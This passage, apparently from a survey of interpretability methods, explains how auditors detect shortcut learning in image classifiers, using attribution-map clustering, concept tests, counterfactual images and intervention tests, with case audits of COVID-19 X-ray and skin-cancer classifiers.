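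These numbers assume that the map highlights the shortcut whenever it is present. Hinns and Martens (2025) point out in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* that a map may fail to do so even if the model consistently relies on the shortcut, so the real numbers are higher. Several methods therefore compute maps for all the images and use software to search for patterns the maps share.

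### Clustering the maps

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) groups maps that look alike. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues introduced it in 2019 in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. A classifier may recognise one class in several ways, such as by the animal in some photographs and by a tag in others, and each way should produce its own kind of map.

The auditor first computes a map for every image of the class, usually with LRP, and shrinks the maps to a coarse grid. Shrinking them speeds up the comparison and makes it less sensitive to small differences. Software then measures the similarity of each pair of maps hᵢ and hⱼ, for example as

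sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two maps' scores, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For example, if the maps have only two regions, the corner and the lungs, and σ is 0.5, then the maps (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), which both highlight the corner, have a similarity of 0.96. The maps (1, 0) and (0, 1), which highlight different regions, have a similarity of 0.02.

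The software usually keeps only the similarities between near neighbours and sets the rest to 0. This gives a graph in which lines connect similar maps. To find groups with few lines between them, the software computes the eigenvectors of

L = I − D⁻¹S

where S is the table of similarities, D contains the sum of each row of S, and I is the identity matrix. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per map, that L merely rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. If the graph consists of completely separate groups, L has as many zero eigenvalues as there are groups. With real maps, these eigenvalues are only close to zero, and a jump in size after the fourth, for example, suggests four groups.

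The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues give each map a few coordinates, and maps from the same group end up close together. An ordinary clustering algorithm can then separate the groups, or the auditor can plot the maps in two dimensions and mark the clusters by hand. Finally, she looks at examples from each cluster and works out what they have in common, which requires knowledge of the subject. For example, a cluster of maps that highlight chest drains looks suspicious only to someone who knows that patients get a drain after the diagnosis.

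### The horses and the copyright tag

The best-known shortcut in this literature comes from PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs of 20 kinds of object. In *Analyzing Classifiers* (2016), Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues compared two classifiers on it. One was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older type that describes small patches of a photograph with hand-designed measurements, summarises them in one long list of numbers, and scores that list with a linear model. The other was a convolutional network trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL VOC. The two recognised horses about equally well.

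Their maps, however, were very different. The convolutional network's maps highlighted the horse and rider. In many photographs, the Fisher-vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, which contained the copyright tag of an archive of horse pictures. According to Hinns and Martens, about 20% of the horse training images had such a tag. The test images came from the same sources, so test accuracy did not reveal the shortcut. Adding the tag to photographs and removing it from others confirmed that the classifier relied on it.

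The comparison does not show that convolutional networks are immune to tags, because the network had first been trained on more than a million other photographs. That training may have given it good features for horses before it was trained on images with the tag.

A shortcut in 20% of the images is also fairly easy to find by looking through the maps, since a random sample of 14 has a 95% chance of including at least one that shows it. In 2019, SpRAy gave a fuller picture by separating the Fisher-vector classifier's horse maps into four clusters: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding surroundings, tags on portrait-format photographs, and tags on landscape-format ones.

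SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the convolutional network that the researchers had missed when they inspected its maps by eye. The network accepted only square images, so they had padded the others at the edges. The padding on aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue, and one cluster of aeroplane maps showed the network relying on it. An audit that compared the two classifiers only on horses would have missed this shortcut.

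### How SpRAy copes with rare groups

The copyright tag was fairly common, and each photograph either had it or did not. In 2026, Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on much harder cases. They trained networks on collections of 1,000 images in which the shortcut nearly always matched the label, and the exceptions formed groups of only 10 images. In one task, the network had to recognise smiling faces in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Every portrait had a watermark, which was usually more opaque on the smiling faces.

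SpRAy had to sort the images in each class by the shortcut, so that the exceptions formed their own cluster. Each collection had two versions, one with a rare group in both classes and one with a rare group only in the second class. The table lists how many images SpRAy assigned to each rare group, with the number assigned correctly in brackets. A perfect result would be 10 (10).

| Task | Shortcut | Rare groups | First class | Second class |
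|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Background brightness | 2 | 10 (10) | 11 (9) |
| Brightness of a small square | Background brightness | 1 | None | 9 (9) |
| Smiling | Opacity of a watermark | 2 | 30 (6) | 12 (7) |
| Smiling | Opacity of a watermark | 1 | None | Failed |
| Blond hair | Gender | 2 | Failed | Failed |
| Blond hair | Gender | 1 | None | Failed |
| Cancer in tissue samples | Colour cast of the hospital | 2 | Failed | 11 (8) |
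| Cancer in tissue samples | Colour cast of the hospital | 1 | None | 11 (9) |

SpRAy worked well for the artificial squares and poorly or not at all for most of the photographs. The small size of some groups explains only part of the poor results. In the last row, the two groups of healthy tissue had 250 images each, but SpRAy's hospital labels for them were only 71% and 65% correct. In a ninth collection, of microscope images of ovarian follicles, the two smaller groups had more than a hundred images each, and the labels were 76% and 63% correct.

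To get even these results, Delzer and Bender had to try many settings, then plot the maps and mark the clusters by hand, because automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups. They also knew which shortcut they were looking for. Most auditors don't, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same results.

Some of the failures would count as discoveries in an audit. In the tissue samples, SpRAy picked out images with a black bar that appeared only in healthy samples. It often grouped the blond-hair portraits by background colour instead of gender. Both patterns could be shortcuts, though Delzer and Bender did not test whether the patterns affected the networks' accuracy.

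The choice of layer mattered most. SpRAy can cluster attributions to the units of an inner layer instead of attributions to pixels, which helps when two features occupy the same part of the image. An intermediate layer worked best for the squares, and layers near the output worked best for the other collections. Maps that were easy to read did not always cluster well. Those of the faces often clustered badly, while less readable maps of the squares clustered well. Because the best layer varies, an auditor should try several before concluding that a network has only one strategy.

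### Grouping by what the map highlights

When SpRAy compares maps pixel by pixel, it groups them mainly by position. Suppose a watermark is in the top left corner of one image and the bottom right corner of another. In the example above, their maps would have a similarity of 0.02, no higher than that between a map of a watermark and a map of the lungs. Hinns and Martens argue that SpRAy would therefore split one watermark into several clusters, much as it separated the tags on upright and wide photographs.

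Their alternative, the segment attribution table, groups scores by the name of the thing highlighted. It needs an attribution map of any kind and a segmentation model, which outlines the parts of an image and names them. For each segment with Z pixels, the table records the size of the average score:

|a₁ + a₂ + … + a_Z| / Z

The auditor then averages the entries for each name, such as "eyes" or "watermark", over all images. Positive and negative scores within a segment cancel, so a segment ranks high only if most of its pixels push the prediction in the same direction.

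The average per pixel favours small, intense segments. In one test, the watermark had an average of 0.0135 and the animal's mane 0.0051. If the mane covered 20 times as many pixels as the watermark, its total contribution would be more than seven times as large. The tables also record each segment's total, so an auditor can check both.

Averaging scores over all images can hide a rare shortcut. Suppose a watermark appears in one image out of 100 and has an average score of 0.5 in the images that contain it. Its average over all images is 0.005. Hinns and Martens provide both averages. An auditor looking for rare shortcuts needs the average over the images that contain the feature, along with the number of images used to calculate it.

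The main test used networks trained to tell zebras from horses, with a watermark placed in a random corner of some of the zebra photographs. When 15% or more of the training zebras had a watermark, the tables clearly showed its influence. Accuracy was a much weaker signal. At 25%, the networks' accuracy on test images with and without watermarks differed by only 3.6 percentage points. The gap reached 50 points when the watermark was common enough for a network to rely on it alone. At about 20%, a shortcut like the PASCAL VOC tag is common enough that a table would reveal it, but accuracy might not.

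The test favoured the method because Hinns and Martens had put "watermark" on the list of segments to look for and measured its influence on watermarked images. An auditor who did not think of watermarks could run the segmentation model without a list, but it might miss or mislabel the important segment.

In a second test, which was closer to an audit, Hinns and Martens trained one network on photographs of actions that always took place in typical surroundings, such as climbing on rock walls, and another on more varied photographs. They compared the two networks' tables for three actions. The person was more important to the second network for all three, but came first in only one of the six tables. Training on more varied photographs generally made rock and water less important, but did not eliminate the network's reliance on them.

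### Comparing the network with one that predicts the suspect attribute

Some suspect attributes have no outline that a segmentation model could find. A patient's sex, for example, can affect many parts of a chest X-ray. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, December 2025) describes OSCAR, a method that looks for the influence of such an attribute by comparing three networks. The test model is the one under audit. The sensitive attribute model predicts the patient's sex. The baseline model has the same task as the test model, but its training data are balanced so that sex does not predict the diagnosis.

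For every test image, the auditor computes a map from each network, divides each map into the same regions, and ranks the regions by average score. The median rank of each region over all images gives one profile per network. If the test model relies on sex, its profile should resemble the attribute model's.

Two profiles can also be similar for harmless reasons, for example because most of the useful detail is in the middle of the image. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation, which removes whatever the baseline model's profile can explain. If r is the ordinary correlation between two profiles, and T, A and B stand for the test, attribute and baseline models, the partial correlation is

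ρ = (r_TA − r_TB r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²))

For example, if r_TA is 0.6 and the other two correlations are 0.7, ρ is only 0.22. Most of the apparent agreement between the test and attribute models then comes from what both share with the baseline.

The researchers trained a ResNet-50 to recognise blond hair, using about 10,000 portraits that included only 25 blond men and 25 non-blond women. Its partial correlation with a gender classifier was 0.96 or 0.97, depending on how they divided the images. The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and sex on chest X-rays, and 0.89 for Alzheimer's disease and sex on brain scans.

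High correlations alone would prove little, but these fell when the shortcut became less useful. As the researchers increased each of the two rare groups from 25 to 2,000 images, the correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the portraits. A common alternative check is to test how well a simple classifier can identify gender from the blond-hair network's internal features. Its AUC barely changed, from 0.982 to 0.975, which is further evidence that a network can contain information without relying on it.

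OSCAR requires labels for the suspect attribute, two additional networks, and aligned images, so that a given region shows the same feature in every image. With the same labels, an auditor could compare error rates for groups such as blond men and blond women, which is easier and measures the harm directly. However, OSCAR also shows where in the image the attribute enters the prediction. For the portraits, it highlighted areas such as the lower face. For the X-rays, the contributions were spread widely, so the location was less useful.

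### Patterns that affect only some images

OSCAR takes the median over all images, so it can hide a pattern that occurs in only a minority of them. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026), a follow-up, avoids this by calculating the partial correlation separately for each image and then grouping similar images.

For each region of an image, the researchers take the part of its rank in the test model's map that the baseline model doesn't explain, and do the same for the attribute model's map. They standardise these two values and multiply them to get the region's contribution to the partial correlation. The contributions from all regions form a shortcut map. The researchers make a task map in the same way, comparing the test and baseline models after removing what the attribute model explains. They keep only the positive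 values in both maps, join each image's two maps, and sort the images into groups, eight by default. One of their two sorting methods, non-negative matrix factorisation, lets an image belong partly to several groups.

The researchers tried this on five collections of images: portraits, chest X-rays, birds on different backgrounds, tissue samples and photographs of skin lesions. In one group of portraits, the network misclassified nine of the ten most typical images, compared with about 13% of all portraits. Nine of these ten images showed men and eight showed people with blond hair, so most were of blond men, who were rare in the training data. The researchers displayed the groups with the most errors, so this example is not representative.

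A better test relied on images that were not used to form the groups. The researchers estimated each group's error rate on half of the test images and used it to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% contained substantially more than 20% of the errors in all five collections, for both convolutional networks and transformers. An auditor with limited time could start with these images.

Because the product of two negative numbers is positive, a region can score highly in a shortcut map when both models rank it lower than expected. An auditor might then assume that the network relies on a bright region when it gives that region little weight. Masking the highlighted regions also had weak and inconsistent effects, so the maps are better for choosing images to inspect than for proving what a network uses.

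### Asking people to label a network's features

OSCAR and the shortcut groups both start from an attribute the auditor already suspects. In the earlier *Salient Imagenet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) started instead from a network's own features and asked people which ones belonged to the object. Like Wong and colleagues, they used a network trained to resist adversarial noise, in this case a ResNet-50.

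For each of 232 ImageNet classes, Singla and Feizi multiplied the average value of each deep feature by its weight in the last layer, which gives the feature's average contribution to the class's logit. They kept the five features with the largest contributions for each class, for a total of 1,160 pairs of a class and a feature.

Five online workers judged whether the feature in each pair was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. They saw the five images that activated the feature most strongly, maps of the regions responsible, and versions of the images altered to strengthen the feature. The altered versions helped when a map was ambiguous. For example, one map covered both a cougar and the wires of its enclosure, and the altered image showed that the feature responded to the wires.

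By majority vote, 160 of the 1,160 features lay outside the main object, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one such feature. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features lay outside the object. Features ranked fourth or fifth were more often outside the object than those ranked higher, so a longer list would probably have revealed more such features.

Singla and Feizi then extended these labels from five judged images per feature to 65, without further judgments. For each feature, they took the 65 images of the class that activated it most strongly and used the feature's activation in each image to mark the relevant region. To check this, they showed workers the five images with the strongest activation and the five with the weakest. For 152 of the 160 features outside the object, or 95%, most workers agreed that both sets highlighted the same thing.

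The resulting collection, Salient ImageNet, has 52,521 images. An auditor can use it to test a different network, which she needs to do because that network may rely on different features. Singla and Feizi tested an ordinary ResNet-50 by adding noise to the marked regions. Without noise, it recognised 95.4% of images of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any feature outside the bird, such as the water, reduced its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, but noise on features of the bird itself reduced it by at most 4.6. The method can't find features that no single region shows, such as gender, and it only covers classes that people have labelled.

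### Testing for a concept

An auditor who can name a suspect pattern and collect examples of it can test for it directly. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced such a test, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV).

To test whether a network's "zebra" logit depends on stripes, the auditor collects images with stripes and images without them. She runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The weights of this classifier form a vector v, which points from activations without stripes towards activations with stripes. For each zebra image, she then calculates

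S = g·v

where g is the gradient of the zebra logit with respect to that layer's activations. If S is positive, a small step towards more stripes raises the logit. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S is positive. For example, if S is 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2 in four images, the score is 3/4. The score ignores the size of the effect, so a barely positive value counts as much as a large one.

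Any two sets of images produce a direction and a score, even if the images in each set have nothing in common. The auditor therefore repeats the test with several random sets in place of the striped images, and trusts the result only if the score for stripes clearly differs from the random sets' scores.

Haufe and colleagues' warning about the weights of linear models applies here too. Suppose the two channels in their example, s + d and d, are activations, and the signal s is the concept. The classifier's weights are again 1 and −1. If the network's logit depends only on the second activation, g is (0, 1) and S is −1, so the concept seems to lower the logit even though the network doesn't use it. Delzer and Bender describe an alternative that replaces the weights with the covariance between each activation and the concept, divided by the variance of the concept. This gives the vector (1,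 0) and the correct S of 0. When Delzer and Bender used the vectors to repair networks, this alternative usually worked better than classifier weights.

TCAV's main limit is that the auditor must think of a concept before testing for it. She could test a pneumonia network for ribs, drains and pacemakers and never think of the metal token in the corner. Two tools from 2026 can suggest what to test. *UNBOX* describes what a class responds to using only the network's outputs, so an auditor without the weights can also use it. A tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration uses the data to list suspect features before anyone explains a model.

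### Using the groups to repair a network

Once an auditor has found a shortcut, the developer can try to remove it. Delzer and Bender compared five repair methods on their nine collections. They measured average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies for the four combinations of label and shortcut, so rare combinations counted as much as common ones.

Four of the methods need to know which images contain the shortcut. One, deep feature reweighting, refits the last layer, and another gives more weight in training to the groups with the largest errors. The other two use a concept vector for the shortcut. One removes the vector's direction from the network's activations, and the other penalises the network for responding to it.

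The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, does not need these labels. It generates counterfactual images and asks a teacher whether the true class has changed along with the prediction. If only the watermark has changed, for example, the method adds the image to the training data with its original label. This gives the rare groups more examples.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine collections and the second highest on two others. On the squares with two rare groups, it raised accuracy from 51.1% to 94.5%, while deep feature reweighting reached only 52.1%. Reweighting was at a disadvantage because its developers recommend refitting on separate images, and Delzer and Bender had to reuse the training images. Delzer and Bender could not find out why counterfactual knowledge distillation left accuracy unchanged at 75.4%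 on one version of the tissue samples.

Delzer and Bender also replaced the human expert with a second network that they had trained on balanced data, which a developer with a biased collection would not normally have. The results are therefore closer to what the method can achieve with a reliable expert willing to check thousands of images.

The methods that depend on shortcut labels generally did worse with SpRAy's labels than with true ones. On the smiling faces, the penalty method reached 68.7% with true labels and 57.0% with SpRAy's. Much of this loss came from choosing the wrong version of the repaired network. The validation data contained only two images from each rare group, and when some of these were mislabeled, a network that still relied on the watermark could look best. For a shortcut this rare, finding or making more of the exceptional images may help more than improving the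 repair method.

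## Confirming a suspicion by changing the image

An attribution map, a cluster of maps or a concept score can make an auditor suspect a feature, but it does not prove that the classifier relies on that feature. For example, in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments with planted tags, a tag often stood out in the maps of networks that ignored it. The auditor can test her suspicion with an intervention, which means deliberately changing one feature of an image to see whether the prediction changes. If she pastes a tag onto an X-ray and changes nothing else, any difference in the prediction comes from either the tag or the act of pasting, and a control can separate the two.

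The map is still useful for deciding what to change. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing it on images that contain the suspected feature, for the class that the feature goes with in the training data. In their hand X-rays, the letters "MGH" marked children who had not reached puberty. A map computed for a different age group could easily have failed to show the problem.

### From a suspicion to a test

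The auditor should first write down a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, such as "Pasting this tag into the top left corner makes the network more likely to predict pneumonia." This prediction names the feature, the place and the class, whereas "The network uses the corner" is too vague.

An auditor can test a suspected feature by adding it to images that lack it and removing it from images that have it. Adding it shows whether the feature is enough to change a prediction, and removing it shows whether the prediction depends on it. The results can differ if, for example, a network predicts pneumonia whenever it detects either a tag or signs of disease. Removing the tag from a sick patient's X-ray doesn't change the prediction, but adding it to a healthy patient's X-ray produces a false diagnosis, which an auditor who only removed tags from sick patients' X-rays would miss.

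Each edit needs a control of the same size. A blank patch in the same position shows how much of the effect comes from covering those pixels, and random patches from other images show the effect of pasting in any patch. The auditor selects the images before seeing any results, then counts how many predictions change with the feature and how many change with the control.

Researchers can sometimes make the change before taking the photograph, which avoids editing artefacts. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, a doctoral thesis (DeGrave, 2024), describes an earlier test of a skin cancer classifier approved for use in Europe. The investigators compared its outputs before and after they marked patients' skin with gentian violet, a dye that surgeons use, and found that the classifier relied partly on the dye.

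### The spurious score

Adebayo and colleagues turned the adding test into a number, the spurious score. It covers only images that lack the feature and that the network does not already assign to the feature's class:

spurious score = images that switch to the feature's class when it is added / all images tested

In their 2022 experiments, they counted a network as reliant on a planted feature if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if the score was below 0.1 for every class and all three planted features.

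These cut-offs gave the researchers clear cases to compare and leave a wide gap between them, but they are not safety limits. A tag with a score of 0.09 could still cause about 900 false diagnoses if it appeared on the X-rays of 10,000 healthy patients.

In an invented example, an auditor has 200 X-rays without a tag, and a network classifies all of them as healthy. When she pastes a tag onto them, the network classifies 178 as pneumonia. When she instead pastes on a blank patch of the same size, it classifies 6 as pneumonia. The spurious score is 178/200 = 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 0.93), and the score for the control is 6/200 = 0.03 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.06).

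The intervals are far apart, so the tag clearly matters. But the interval for the tag includes the cut-off of 0.85, so 200 images are not quite enough to show that the network is above it. If the same share of predictions switched, about 310 images would be enough.

### Erasing objects and swapping backgrounds

Erasing a feature is harder than pasting one, because the auditor has to fill the gap. Inpainting software fills it with pixels that match the surroundings. If the prediction changes when she erases a marker and fills the gap, but not when she does the same to an empty area of the same size, the network probably relied on the marker in that image.

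An unchanged prediction proves less, because the network may now rely on another shortcut still in the image. The inpainting software may also have left a faint outline of the marker. If the software was trained on X-rays that nearly all have a marker in that corner, it may paint in a new one, so the auditor has to look at the edited images. Inpainting also doesn't help with features that have no outline, such as contrast.

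A background swap tests whether a classifier recognises an object by its surroundings. For the waterbird example in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, an auditor would cut a waterbird out of its photograph and paste it onto a forest. The bird should come from outside the training set because, according to the survey, large networks can memorise the few training images that break the usual pairing of bird and background. Such a network might recognise a familiar bird on any background.

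Cutting and pasting leaves sharp edges and mismatched light, so the right control is to paste the same bird onto a different lake. Suppose the prediction changes to "landbird" for 60 of 100 waterbirds when they are pasted into a forest, and for 15 when they are pasted onto another lake. The change from water to forest then accounts for roughly 45 of the 60 errors, and the pasting accounts for the rest.

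The swap can't show which part of the background matters. The network may respond to trees, to the colour green or to the absence of reflections. Some combinations of animal and background are also impossible in nature. A swimming duck has no visible legs, so on a forest floor it looks unlike any bird in a real photograph, and the network's output may be a poor guide to how it treats real ducks on land.

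### Generating the changed image

Nobody can paste a coarser skin texture or a different patient posture into an image, and the auditor may not know what to change in the first place. A generative model, which is a network trained to produce images, can help with both problems. To make counterfactual images for a classifier, the developer trains the generative model to minimise a weighted sum of three quantities:

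distance from the wanted prediction + difference from the original image + lack of realism

A second network, trained to tell generated images from real ones, usually measures how unrealistic an image is. The two networks together form a generative adversarial network (GAN). Without the realism term, minimizing the loss would often produce adversarial noise.

The auditor compares the original image with the edited one to see what changed, but several things may change together. Suppose most patients with a chest drain also have heart-monitor leads on their chest. An image-editing model trained on their X-rays will tend to add leads whenever it adds a drain. If the drain raises the classifier's logit by 1 and the leads raise it by 2, the auditor sees a rise of 3 and may attribute all of it to the drain, because the drain is more conspicuous. She can find the mistake only by adding the drain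 and the leads separately.

A generative model can also change features that the classifier ignores. For example, if it makes every image slightly smoother, the auditor could wrongly conclude that the classifier responds to smoothness.

### An audit of COVID-19 classifiers

DeGrave and colleagues used nearly all of these techniques in their COVID-19 audit, posted in 2020 and published in 2021. They started from a gap in performance. Their first dataset combined 408 X-rays from publications and websites, most of them positive, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Their second dataset, from a single region of Spain, had 96,270 negative images from one hospital and 1,596 positive images from several.

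A network trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources, but only 0.76 on the Spanish images. The AUC of a network trained on the Spanish images fell further, from 0.995 on its own sources to 0.70 on the first dataset. The researchers had expected fewer shortcuts in data from one region.

They then tested other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks had a similar gap, so the size of the network was not the cause. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so the published X-rays might have shown more obvious disease than the Spanish ones. To check this, the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. Most of the gap remained, with AUCs of 0.973 and 0.74.

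To see what the networks used, DeGrave and colleagues computed maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many real images as baselines. The maps highlighted the lungs, but also laterality markers, image edges, printed arrows and shoulders. Developers of earlier COVID-19 classifiers had also looked at maps and noticed nothing wrong, but according to DeGrave and colleagues, they reported maps for only one to three images each.

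The researchers also trained a CycleGAN, a pair of generative models in which G turns negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and F does the reverse. A penalty on the difference between F(G(x)) and x discourages unnecessary changes, since F must recover the original. The models made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders.

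The CycleGAN learned from the data rather than from the classifiers, so these changes show what a classifier could use. To test whether their classifiers did use it, DeGrave and colleagues ran them on the transformed images. The AUC dropped from 0.991 to 0.14 for the first dataset and from 0.995 to 0.11 for the second, so the classifiers now ranked most pairs of images in the wrong order. The changes included most of what the classifiers relied on, but the test can't separate the effect of changing the markers from the effect of changing the lungs.

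To test the suspicion, the researchers edited the X-rays by hand, swapping the markers between images. They measured how much the swap changed the model's log odds of COVID-19 and compared this with the effect of 1,000 random patches. In one pair of images, the swap lowered the log odds for the positive image from 10.00 to 4.37, more than any of the random patches did. It raised the log odds for the negative image from −13.86 to −0.01, and only 4 of the random patches raised them more.

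Converted to a probability, the negative image's score rose from about one in a million to almost exactly 50%, while the positive image's fell from nearly 100% to 98.8%. With a 50% threshold, neither image would have changed class, so a count of changed predictions would have missed both effects. An auditor who can see scores should therefore record them along with the labels.

The shoulders gave a similar result. They tended to be at the upper border in positive images. When the researchers copied the shoulders of a negative image into its top corners, the log odds rose by about 6.5, and again only 4 of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

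The result from one pair of images could be due to chance, so DeGrave and colleagues repeated both edits on random samples of 20 X-rays. In all 20 cases, the targeted edit changed the output more than the average random edit did. This is strong evidence that the networks used markers and shoulder position, but it does not show how much of the performance loss each feature caused.

Cropping the images to remove most of the markers and retraining the networks did not improve performance at new hospitals. DeGrave suspects that the retrained networks used other shortcuts, possibly including the direction of the X-ray beam. In the first dataset, front-to-back views made up 40% of the NIH images and 26% of those from publications and websites. In the second, from Spain, they made up 4.7% of the negative images and 58.1% of the positive ones, so a rule learned from one dataset would fail on the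 other.

Training a network on better data, with positive and negative images from the same Spanish hospitals and the same period, helped more. This training set had about a twentieth as many images as the second dataset, but the network's AUC on the first dataset was 0.80 instead of 0.70. Its AUC on images from its own sources was 0.79, so the gap between internal and external performance had disappeared, but so had the high internal scores.

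A later study supports this explanation. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals.

### An audit of skin cancer classifiers

The colour, texture and pattern of a mole are harder to point at on a map than markers or shoulders, so DeGrave, Cai and colleagues built their audit around counterfactual images. They posted the paper in May 2023 as *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, and the final version appeared that December as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

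They audited five classifiers. DeepDerm is a copy of a well-known academic system, and ModelDerm is an academic system with a later version approved for use in Europe. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are smartphone apps. The researchers built the fifth, SIIM-ISIC, based on the winner of a 2020 competition. The developers of other prominent systems declined to share their weights.

The task was to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless look-alikes such as moles. The researchers used 20,260 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument, and 889 ordinary photographs. They also tested the classifiers on a third collection, which had not been used to train any of them, and none performed satisfactorily.

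The researchers trained a separate generative model for each classifier and each of the two main collections. The model made two versions of every image, one that the classifier labeled benign and one it labeled malignant. Comparing these versions with each other, rather than with the original, excludes any change that the model makes to all its images. The researchers also modified an existing method so that the model learned to change a feature only if doing so moved the prediction in the intended direction.

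They discarded pairs that did not get the intended predictions or that had visible defects. Two dermatologists then independently examined the thousands of remaining pairs in random order, without knowing which version was which. Each dermatologist first chose the image that looked more like melanoma, then described in their own words every difference they noticed. The table gives the main results.

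| Attribute | Effect on the classifiers | Medical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Dermatologists use it |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards malignant | Dermatologists use it |
| Irregular network of pigment | Towards malignant for three classifiers on dermoscopic images | Dermatologists use it |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | Debatable, since they can be a sign of sun exposure |
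| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually towards benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes towards malignant on photographs | None established, though hair may hint at the part of the body |
| Pinker skin across the whole image | Depends on the classifier | None, probably lighting or colour balance |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards malignant on photographs | Unclear, could be skin tone or lighting |

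A darker lesion was the most common difference for every classifier. However, the number of pairs in which an attribute differs is an imperfect measure of its effect, because it also depends on how many images the attribute applies to, how easily the generative model can change it, and how readily dermatologists notice it.

A doctor might also make some of these errors. Scanoma classified a benign lesion as malignant partly because of its dark colour and irregular pigment, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have ordered a biopsy too. ModelDerm's error on a real melanoma was harder to justify, because the version of the image that it correctly classified as malignant had a lighter lesion, redder skin and less hair.

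The researchers confirmed the effect of one attribute, colour, in a separate test. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and recorded how the predictions changed. Making the images pinker moved DeepDerm's predictions towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, as the counterfactual images had suggested. A different lamp or camera setting could therefore change a diagnosis.

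They could not do the same for most other attributes, because no tool could reliably add, for example, an irregular pigment network without altering something else. The evidence for those attributes is therefore weaker. It shows that the changes in a pair together altered the prediction, and the modified training makes it likely, but not certain, that each change contributed.

The generative models could not show whether a classifier that responds to darker surrounding skin is responding to skin tone or to lighting. Responding to skin tone would make it unfair to patients with dark skin, and responding to lighting would make it unreliable for everyone. DeGrave reports further experiments on image brightness, but the results varied with how the researchers changed it, so the question remained open.

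The dermatologists could also report only what they could see and describe. The table would leave out any pattern that a network detects but people can't, and any feature that rarely appears in the images, such as a sticking plaster.

### Newer image generators

More recent counterfactual tools use diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in many small steps. At each step, the gradient of a classifier can steer the image towards the wanted class. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* used this method in 2025 to generate images of the retina. Experts could not tell the generated colour photographs from real ones, but they identified the generated cross-sectional scans more often than chance.

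Such realism is useful for teaching, one of the method's intended purposes, but a realistic image is not necessarily a faithful explanation. A generator that has learned what diabetic eye disease looks like can add convincing lesions even if the classifier being audited relies on something else. The auditor has to check that the generated image changes the prediction of the audited classifier, not just that of the classifier that guided the generator.

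In 2026, *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* presented MoPaDi, a similar tool for auditing classifiers of cancer tissue. Its developers argue that maps mainly locate the important regions, and that viewers who see what they expect in them may overestimate the classifier. Counterfactual images show what changed within a region, but people can misinterpret those too. The blinded comparison in the dermatology audit is a good safeguard against this and works with any generator.

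### Counting errors in labelled groups

An auditor can also compare error rates between labelled groups, such as men and women, without using explanations or edited images. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (Tong and Kagal, 2020) tested whether explanations could replace this comparison.

The researchers collected photographs of doctors and nurses, with 200 images for each combination of occupation and labelled attributes. They then trained five versions of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on different mixtures of men and women. In the most extreme mixtures, all the doctors were one gender and all the nurses the other.

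For each network, the researchers examined 50 Grad-CAM maps per group and counted a map as biased if it highlighted the face, the hair or headwear typical of one gender. They also ran TCAV with the concepts "man" and "woman". The table compares the results with the true accuracy gap between men and women in the same occupation, which is given in percentage points. The other columns are percentages or differences between percentages.

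| Men among doctors, women among nurses | True accuracy gap | Biased maps with a wrong prediction | All biased maps | Gender gap in errors among biased maps | Gap in TCAV scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.4 | 9.5 | 19.0 | 59.6 | 44.0 |
| 75% | 3.7 | 6.5 | 20.0 | 15.7 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.5 | 16.0 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 25% | 9.2 | 4.0 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 32.5 |
| 0% | 25.9 | 7.0 | 19.0 | 39.3 | 34.5 |

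The share of biased maps was nearly useless as a measure, because it was 16% for the balanced network and 19% for the two most biased ones. An auditor would not have a balanced network to compare with, so she could not tell that 16% was the normal level.

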